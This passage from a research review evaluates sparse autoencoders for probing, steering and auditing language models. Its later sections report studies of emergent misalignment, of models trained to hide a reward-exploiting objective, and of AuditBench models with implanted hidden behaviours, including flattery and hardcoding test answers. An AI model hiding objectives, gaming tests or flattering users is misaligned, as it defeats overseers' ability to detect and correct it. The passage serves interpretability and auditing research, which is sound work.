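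This result applies to the method as it stood in 2024. Later work on SAE-based unlearning includes *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

### Steering a model's answers

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes so that its answer has a desired property. Templeton and colleagues did this when they raised the value of an entry for scam emails. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to compare SAEs with other steering methods, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B.

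Each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the other two scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method gets no credit for gibberish that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

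Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The table gives averages over the four layers. "Difference in means" is the direction from the average negative example to the average positive one. ReFT-r1 is their own method, which learns to detect and steer together.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
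| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry, from its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not possible |

The objection about labels applies here, because most of the other methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas the ordinary SAE method used an entry whose automatically written description matched the concept. When Wu and colleagues used the labels to choose a better entry, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This closed about nine tenths of the gap to the best method, so the missing labels explain most of the difference in detection. But counting words did almost as well as the improved SAE, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary alone.

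Labels did not improve steering. The entries that were best at detecting a concept were slightly worse at producing it, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE. Evidently, a direction that separates two groups of activations is not always a good direction for steering. The probing studies are therefore limited as evidence about steering, and "simpler methods beat SAEs" is too broad a summary. Difference in means did beat SAEs, but the margin was small compared with the gap between either method and prompting.

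Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope's own entries, which should favour SAEs. But these descriptions are often shallow and cover particular words rather than more abstract meanings. The researchers attributed the SAEs' poor scores at least partly to this shallowness.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this point in *Steering LLMs?*, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. They looked for dictionary entries that were active mainly in posts with a particular tag, used the tag as the entry's description, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these entries came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but remained below prompting.

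The result suggests that bad descriptions had hidden some of what the SAEs could do. However, Jørgensen and Hansen took their LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on a different set of concepts, and did not run LoRA on the Stack Exchange topics. Those topics may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Selecting the dictionary entries that fit some tag well also shows only that good steering entries exist, and there may not be one for the particular concept someone needs to steer.

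They also argued that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Prompting is the right choice for someone who just wants a model to write about baseball. But for testing whether SAEs find better directions than other methods, difference in means is a more informative baseline, because it intervenes on activations in the same way SAEs do.

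*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. It has questions in 32 languages, and its score combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. On Llama-3.1-8B, difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the raw activations and 42.3 when applied to the SAE's code. Prompting scored about 67. A method that changes selected individual neurons scored 80.1, although superposition had seemed to make single neurons unpromising targets.

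Both methods subtract one average from another, but the best settings used layer 20 for the raw activations and layer 25 for the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that SAEs were available for only some of the model's layers. The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 therefore shows that one complete procedure worked better than the other, but not how much of the difference was due to the SAE.

A mismatch of this kind can also favour SAEs. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that on Gemma-2-9B, an SAE method appeared to have more effect than dense steering for the same total change to the activations. But the SAE method acted on a single layer, while dense steering spread its change over all of them. When dense steering acted on only that same layer, it had the larger effect. The SAE method had even larger leads on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B,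 but Luo and colleagues measured those only against dense steering spread over all layers, so it is unclear whether they would remain if dense steering were limited to the same layer.

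## Whether the sparse autoencoders themselves were faulty, 2024 to 2026

Simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in most of these comparisons, but the SAEs of the time may have been poor versions of the tool researchers had been waiting for. Since 2024 several groups have tested whether dictionary entries match the concepts a model represents. They found defects that better training might remove and others that may come from the activations themselves.

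### Entries that miss obvious examples

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs on identifying the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. An SAE entry may seem to mean "starts with S" but be inactive on some words that start with S, because a more specific entry activates in its place. They called this "feature absorption".

An invented example shows why training produces it. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "snake" as (0, 1). The word "sun" then has the activation (1, 0), and "snake" has (1, 1), because it also starts with S. Two different dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly:

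| "Starts with S" entry | "Snake" entry | Code for "sun" | Code for "snake" | Sum of the code for "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary for the same reason that it favours a "red circle" entry over separate entries for "red" and "circle". The limit on active entries in a TopK SAE has a similar effect, since the second dictionary uses one active entry for "snake" instead of two. But in the second dictionary, the "starts with S" entry is inactive on "snake". Someone who reads the texts that activate this entry will find only words that start with S, and may mistake it for a reliable detector. An entry for harmful requests could similarly miss a common type of harmful request that has its own entry.

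According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), the sparsity objective causes absorption whenever concepts form a hierarchy, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity does not remove it. Bal, an independent researcher, also found silent entries without any hierarchy. He trained SAEs on a tiny artificial network that represented 22 concepts in 8 dimensions, and used cosine similarity to find the entries whose directions matched the true ones. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching entries were never active when their concept was present, compared with 17 in a badly trained one.

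One cause was that the network stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions. If the sign is ignored, a single entry matches both concepts, but its score is positive for only one and becomes 0 for the other, so it can't detect the second concept. Researchers can still steer the network's output for that concept by pushing activations along the entry's direction. Bal also checked an SAE for GPT-2, where only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching entry and one of the seven was silent. Seven matches are too few to show how common the problem is in real models.

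### Different dictionaries from the same data

SAE training starts from random weights, so researchers can train two SAEs on the same activations and compare the results. In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their dictionary entries. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), trained smaller dictionaries on ten models and counted an entry as shared if its cosine similarity with some entry in the other run was at least 0.7. By this measure, runs of a standard TopK SAE shared between 47% and 66% of their entries.

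If two runs differ in a third or more of their entries, researchers have no reason to treat either dictionary as the complete list of the model's features. The difference matters less for a monitor that tracks one concept, as long as every run produces an entry for that concept.

The percentages may also overstate the disagreement. Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that groups of entries from different runs largely cover the same regions of activation space, even when the individual entries differ.

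The training method explains some of the disagreement. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the code to TopK SAEs for Pythia-1.4B. A moderate penalty raised the share of entries that recurred across runs from 62.5% to 79%, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. A much stronger penalty raised the share to 93%, but the SAE then used about 8 active entries instead of 64 and reconstructed activations badly. Agreement between runs does not show that the entries are right, since this kind of penalty also rewards absorption and could lead every run to the same mistake.

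### Scores that partly random dictionaries can match

Nobody can read millions of dictionary entries, so researchers usually rely on the automatic scoring that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for single neurons in 2023 and Huben and colleagues later used. In Delisle and Tan's version, one language model describes an entry. A second model is given only the description and new texts, up to 50 that activate the entry and 50 that don't, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the AUC of those predictions.

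The score depends heavily on the choice of inactive texts. For random entries from Gemma-2-9B, it averaged 0.83 with random inactive texts, but 0.68 when Delisle and Tan chose inactive texts that activated an entry with a similar direction. The descriptions often captured the general subject but not what set an entry apart from its neighbours.

A good score may also reflect the text more than the model. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in several settings these SAEs had average interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained networks. A plausible reason is that even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time. An SAE can then find entries for particular words, and such entries are easy to describe.

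Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted kinds. The first kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, and the second kept its encoder weights fixed at random values. The third could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the standard measures detect meaningful entries, ordinary SAEs should score much higher on them than all three restricted kinds.

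| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The margins are small, but the third baseline is less random than it sounds. Suppose an entry starts out perpendicular to the direction of some concept. It may move to

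new direction = 0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × concept's direction

which satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a good deal about the model. The two fully frozen baselines are a stricter test, and Korznikov and colleagues describe them as competitive too. Their experiment is strong evidence that the usual scores can't certify a dictionary, and weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing meaningful.

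### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues could check the entries directly on artificial data. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding together an average of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries, which nobody knows for a real model.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three SAE designs recovered almost none. One of those three found only 3 features, although it explained about two thirds of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%. In the second case, all four mainly found the most common features and explained about 71% of the variation.

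This test separates rebuilding activations from finding features more clearly than any test on a real model can. The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder's design, since TopK succeeded completely on data where the others failed. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active entries, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The low recovery rates don't transfer directly to language models, whose features are probably not random directions that appear independently.

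### Benchmarks that could not guide repairs

Researchers have proposed many new SAE designs and mostly judge them with SAEBench, a collection of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six SAEBench measures by running each one repeatedly on the same SAE, following the scores during training, and, where possible, comparing them with the truth on artificial data.

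Two of the measures failed. One trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which all doctors are men, then switches off the entries most associated with gender and checks how much of the bias disappears. The other switches off the entries that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for related classes still work. When the tests switched off 500 entries, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

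The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of one design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the versions clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A researcher who trained each version once and picked the one with the highest score would often have picked a lucky run. Real improvements to SAEs may therefore have gone unnoticed, and some reported improvements may have been noise.

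The most reliable measure was the probing test built on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Repeated runs on the same SAE varied so little that a difference of 0.008 in accuracy was meaningful. Benchmark noise is therefore a poor explanation for the negative probing results.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

SAE probes did especially badly on shifted inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied one kind of shift, in which SAEs are trained on some pairs of concepts and tested on pairs that never occurred together in training. For example, the training texts might combine violence with fiction and fiction with instructions, while the test texts combine violence with instructions.

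One suspect was the encoder. It computes the code in a single quick step that it learned from the training data, so it may rely on which concepts usually occur together. An older method called FISTA instead searches for the best sparse code separately for each activation, in many small steps, and needs only the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used it to find out which part of the SAE was at fault:

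- With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations.
- With the dictionary that an SAE had learned, FISTA did not close the gap.

The problem was therefore mainly that the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong. An older method of learning dictionaries did better on small problems but also failed when there were many concepts.

In tests on real models, searching for each code separately beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, it was the only label-free method to beat probes on the raw activations. These results support the view that SAEs were a poor version of the tool, since another method got more from the same activations, but they are far from showing that the better version would outperform dense probes on large models.

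The paper's theory also predicts that linear probes should fail on new combinations of concepts, because a boundary that is straight in terms of concepts can become curved when the concepts overlap. Yet the linear probe of Smith and colleagues was almost perfect on unfamiliar requests. Either those requests did not contain the combinations that make probes fail, or harmful intent is easier to read than the concepts in the artificial data.

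### One direction with most of the variation

Delisle and Tan found a different defect, which affects both SAE training and the usual measures of SAE quality. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few positions of the activation vector, often at the first token. Attention heads attend to tokens with these values by default when no other token is relevant. In the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan studied, the values were so large that a single direction accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations.

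An SAE rebuilds this direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors elsewhere. If *w* is the direction's share of the variation, then

total unexplained = *w* × (unexplained along the direction) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained elsewhere)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 0.99888 and the first term is close to 0. The SAE left 33% of the variation elsewhere unexplained, but this adds only 0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0004 to the total. By the usual score, the SAE would have explained 99.96% of the variation.

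The dominant direction also makes the dictionary less stable across training runs. Suppose the activation is (100, 0). One run may rebuild it from the entries (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 83.3, so that their second numbers cancel. Another run may use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a strength of 62.5. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so a TopK SAE's training loss doesn't favor either one as long as its limit allows two active entries.

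These entries also rank high on a common measure of importance, which is how much worse the model predicts text when researchers set an entry to 0. Removing the first entry in the example leaves (50, −66.7), which introduces a large false value. The top-ranked entries were therefore often arbitrary. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 top-ranked entries had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

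Delisle and Tan's repair is to subtract the dominant component from each activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the SAE's output.

| Model | Share of the dominant direction | Top 50 entries that recur, before and after | Unexplained elsewhere, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% and 99.5% | 33.0% and 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% and 73% | 14.1% and 13.7% |
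| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% and 94.5% | 25.5% and 24.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92% and 94.5% | 21.7% and 21.5% |

After the repair, the ranking improved greatly in every badly affected model, but reconstruction improved much less, except in Qwen. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstructed ones did 44% less damage to its predictions than before the repair, compared with about 1% to 11% less in the other models. For an existing SAE, omitting from the ranking any entries that partly align with the dominant direction works nearly as well and needs no retraining.

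The better ranking also helped with editing in Pythia-1.4B. Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five entries from the top 50. This never worked with the original ranking, but it worked in 32% of cases with the corrected ranking and in 37.5% with the repaired SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65% in all three conditions.

### Whether this defect explains the probing results

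Dictionaries that miss a third of the relevant variation do not easily explain why SAE probes failed, because the main probing studies used Gemma-2-9B, and the two Gemma-2 models were the least affected of the ten models.

That comparison may not apply to the probing studies, which used DeepMind's Gemma Scope rather than SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves. Delisle and Tan also examined the released dictionaries, and for most of Gemma Scope, the error outside the dominant direction was only slightly larger than the total error. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, halfway through the model, it was 1.56 times as large. One dictionary there left 27% of the variation outside that direction unexplained, compared with the 18% that the usual score suggests. Both probing studies worked near the middle of this model, so their dictionaries were probably somewhat worse than they looked, but not nearly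 as bad as those for Qwen.

Delisle and Tan got more direct evidence by training probes on four tasks about sentiment, news topics and emotion, before and after the repair. The table shows the probes' average accuracy.

| Model | 20 entries, original SAE | 20 entries, repaired SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.9% | 79.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 79.3% | 86.4% |
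| Gemma-2-9B | 79.8% | 80.1% | 86.4% |

The repair changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model tested, including Qwen, where the defect was worst. Probes on the raw activations were still more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B, on which Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments, has a strongly dominant direction, but almost entirely because of the first token. Without that token, the direction's share falls from 97% to 3%, and the probes in those experiments read the last token.

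Massive activations therefore probably do not explain the poor probing results. This is an inference, since Delisle and Tan did not rerun the earlier studies. Their four tasks did not include harmful requests, and the dictionaries they trained were much smaller than many of the released ones.

### Repairs, and what they may not reach

Several defects look repairable. Massive activations are easy to fix, and some developers had already reduced the problem by rescaling activations or leaving out the extreme ones. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2025 study in which Saraswatula and Klindt rescaled activations so that no direction dominated. Probing with a few entries improved even though reconstruction got worse, which suggests that researchers had been partly wrong to optimise for reconstruction.

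Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to rebuild activations on its own, then a larger part, and finally the whole. In the "snake" example, suppose the first part contains only "starts with S". Using that entry for the activation (1, 1) leaves an error of 1, while leaving it inactive gives an error of 2, so training now favors activating the general entry on "snake". But a Matryoshka SAE was one of the three designs that recovered only 7% to 9% of the features in the artificial data. It found a few more of the moderately common features and missed some of the most common ones.

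Instability is harder to remove. After Delisle and Tan's repair, most of the top 50 dictionary entries recurred, but the share of the whole dictionary that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. Either training still fails to find the right set of features, or no single right set exists.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues set out conditions under which a unique answer exists. For a known dictionary, no two sparse codes may produce the same activation. This usually holds for random directions if the space has enough dimensions, roughly

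dimensions needed ≈ *k* × ln(*n*/*k*)

for *n* concepts of which *k* are active at once. With a million concepts and 100 active, that is about 920 dimensions, well within the 4,096 of a typical model. The same formula gives about 101 for the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, which had 100 dimensions, so their test was close to the limit. TopK's near-perfect result shows that it was still possible to find the features, and that the other designs failed although there was a right answer. Poor recovery alone is thus no evidence that a unique set of features doesn't exist.

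Finding the dictionary also requires varied data, and language may not supply enough variety. For example, every occurrence of "snake" starts with S. If these two concepts always appear with the same relative strength, both dictionaries in the earlier example fit every activation perfectly, and no amount of extra text can show which one the model uses. Researchers would instead have to study how later layers respond to each direction. Features that form a circle, as the days of the week may do, raise a similar problem, since two runs can divide the circle at different points and be equally correct.

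When several dictionaries fit equally well, even a better SAE would learn an arbitrary one of them. Researchers might then do better to compare whole groups of entries, which seem to recur between runs, but the original plan called for a list of separate features.

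## What sparse autoencoders have been useful for, 2025 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that misses some examples of its concept makes a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher an idea worth checking. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on concepts people have already chosen.

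### Known and unknown concepts

In the tasks where simpler methods won, researchers had chosen the concept before they chose a method. They wanted to detect harmful requests, steer a model towards a topic or remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. In other tasks, researchers are trying to find the concept, as when they ask what makes people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it is the answer, though the concept itself can be familiar. A researcher knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that headlines mentioning it get more clicks.

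Researchers cannot answer such a question directly with a linear probe, because they must first choose a property and label examples of it. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 restaurant reviews with ratings. She can train a probe to predict the ratings, but she can't tell from its weights what in the reviews matters. She can also train one to detect mentions of food safety, but only if she already suspects that food safety matters. An SAE, which is trained without labels, gives her thousands of entries, and she can look for the ones that go with low ratings.

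Faulty entries do less harm here than in a detector. Once an SAE has suggested food safety as a topic, the researcher can have a language model mark every review that mentions it, then test the link with ratings without using the SAE. If the entry was inactive on some of those reviews, as the "starts with S" entry was on "snake", the new labels correct the error.

But this check catches only wrong suggestions, so it misses any concept that has no entry. Such omissions are tolerable for someone studying restaurant reviews, who gains from every true pattern she finds, but they are a serious problem for someone who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour in a model.

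### Finding patterns in text

The clearest success against baselines is a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) for generating hypotheses about a collection of texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. A language model turns each text into one vector, and an SAE turns the vector into a sparse code.
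2. A statistical method picks the few entries that best predict the outcome, such as clicks or ratings.
3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate each chosen entry with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference. The description becomes a hypothesis.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a method using sparse autoencoders linked mentions of surprise or shock in news headlines to higher engagement, and mentions of food safety problems in restaurant reviews to lower ratings.

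Movva and colleagues compared the SAE method with four alternatives: selecting numbers directly from the text vectors without an SAE, prompting a language model, topic modelling, and counting short phrases. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment, and earlier SAE results had looked good until someone improved the baseline. Still, the comparison without the SAE is the right test of whether the SAE itself contributes anything.

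Other researchers have built on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* changes the second step to account for factors the researcher specifies. If reviews of expensive restaurants mention wine more often and give higher ratings, for example, "mentions wine" may predict ratings only because it indicates price. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) lists several applications to social science, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* uses SAEs to find the stylistic habits that distinguish AI-written text.

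In most of this work, researchers use a model's vectors to learn about texts, whereas the original aim was to learn about the model. One application is closer to alignment. Movva and colleagues examined data in which people chose between pairs of model answers, the kind of data developers use to train models to behave well. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability, which a developer would want to know before training on the data.

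### Faults in training data

SAEs can also reveal misleading patterns in a dataset that researchers didn't know to look for. Smith and colleagues used one to discover that only the harmless requests in their dataset contained questions. They doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. Because the fault is in the data, the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model they plan to monitor. Someone could check a dataset with a small model that already has an SAE, then train a probe on a larger model.

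Researchers can make discoveries with probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the extra full stops in AI-written text with a linear probe. A probe needs labels, but they don't have to be for the property the researcher discovers. In this case, labels for "AI-written" were enough to reveal the punctuation. An SAE may still have an advantage when there are several faults. Smith and colleagues also found that closing brackets distinguished their two sources of prompts. A probe would combine the evidence from brackets and question marks into a single score, while an SAE can list them separately. Nobody has measured how much this helps in practice.

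### Persona features

The most prominent positive result for alignment came from OpenAI in June 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al.). Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they named emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice in eight subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

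It was not obvious what connects car maintenance with bank robbery, so there was no property to train a probe on. Wang and colleagues instead used an SAE with 2.1 million entries to compare the model before and after the harmful training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the entries by how much their average activity had increased.
2. They took 1,000 of the entries that had increased and steered the original GPT-4o with each.
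3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several others involved sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters from its original training text. Representing a character who gives terrible advice about cars helps the model predict the new training examples, so training strengthens that character, including its other traits.

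The toxic persona feature also became more active before the misalignment score rose. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data, the feature was clearly more active at only 5%, while the score rose above zero only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch, because they had found it by studying visibly misaligned models. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can help people notice a known problem sooner, but not that it can help them notice a problem nobody has seen.

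Wang and colleagues made some progress on that harder task. When they ranked the entries using only the training examples, without the 44 revealing prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone who read those 100 descriptions could have become suspicious, but confirming the suspicion by steering still required a test for the bad behaviour. They described their case as relatively easy because the misbehaviour was known, frequent and simple to grade, and the additional training was short and narrow.

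Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in aligned models and lowered it to near normal in misaligned ones, so the result is not specific to GPT-4o or to OpenAI's SAE. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

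Wang and colleagues wrote that SAEs let them make progress more quickly than simpler ways of studying activations, but their main text has no measured comparison. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction in their activations. One possible baseline would be to find that direction by simple subtraction and then read the texts that lie furthest along it. This might identify the toxic persona without an SAE, though researchers would probably have more trouble separating it from sarcasm.

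### Looking for hidden objectives

Emergent misalignment is easy to see in a model's answers. Hidden objectives are closer to what safety researchers worry about, because auditors don't know what they are looking for and the model may conceal it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are rewarded and not to reveal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing the objective found it. Smith and colleagues cited this study as an example of the kind of exploratory work they still thought SAEs were promising for.

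It is hard to tell from this result how much the SAEs contributed. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes it as teams with interpretability tools outperforming a team that had no access to the data. Data access could explain the outcome just as well as the tools could, and four teams are probably too few to separate the two effects.

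In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such audits repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods of training the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

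| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many plain-text continuations | 58.0% |
| Many messages written in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many answers with a forced beginning | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The three best tools use only the target model's inputs and outputs. An auxiliary model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent reads the target model's responses. Two of the underlying techniques, plain-text continuation and writing the user's messages, were used in the earlier audit by Marks and colleagues.

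SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent succeeded on one version of this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, because entries about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 15 runs with forced beginnings, and in 15 with plain-text continuations. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words.

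In another case the SAE supplied a good clue that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed entries about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue, so part of the poor result may be due to the agent.

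The SAE tool was also more limited than OpenAI's method. It showed the agent the strongest entries on 50 fixed prompts, after a language model had removed the uninformative ones, but it didn't show how the entries had changed from the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025), whose agent compared activations before and after training and identified the subject of the training data much better than baselines that relied on prompting. Adding such a comparison might therefore have improved the SAE results, and OpenAI's success may have come more from comparing two versions of a model than from the SAE.

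AuditBench is still the most direct test of SAEs for finding unknown behaviour, and its models were probably easier to audit than real ones, because the researchers had implanted each behaviour through narrow training. Peng and colleagues' distinction does not explain the result, because the investigator did not know the hidden behaviours and SAEs should excel at that sort of task. The distinction leaves out an alternative to SAEs other than probes, which is a language model that can discover things by writing and reading hundreds of prompts.

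### Four claims about a dictionary

Disagreements about SAEs often come from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and separated four claims that each need their own test.

| Claim | What it means | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The SAE finds the structure that is present in the activations | A match with features known in advance |
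| Description | The description of an entry is right | It predicts the entry's activity on hard, unseen texts |
| Mechanism | The model uses the feature in its own computation | Controlled changes have the predicted effects, and tests rule out other routes |
| Usefulness | The SAE improves a stated task | A gain over a baseline that had the same information |

SAEs can recover 9% of the features in artificial data and still generate good hypotheses about headlines, because the headline task needs only some accurate descriptions. It doesn't need a complete dictionary or features that the language model uses.

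Having entries that are easy to describe is only a weak sign that an SAE is useful. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how easy their entries were to describe with how well they steered the models. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they selected the entries that had the most effect on the model's next word, steering improved by about half and the correlation disappeared.

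Steering can also succeed without revealing how a model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a small invented case makes concrete. Suppose an activation has two numbers. One is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The other determines the model's answer, but is normally 0. A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71) by taking a true statement, (1, 0), and replacing its score along that direction with the score of a false statement, (−1, 0). The score goes from 0.71 to −0.71, so the activation becomes

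(1, 0) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, −1)

The second number is now −1 and the answer changes. Changing the number created a route from truth to the answer that did not exist before, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to judge truth.

The persona results are stronger than this example because the toxic persona feature became more active during training without any intervention, and subtracting it reduced the misbehaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues' standards treat a targeted change with the predicted effect as moderate evidence of a mechanism. Stronger evidence would require testing other ways the training could have produced the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also acknowledged they had only a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

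### A new use after a failure

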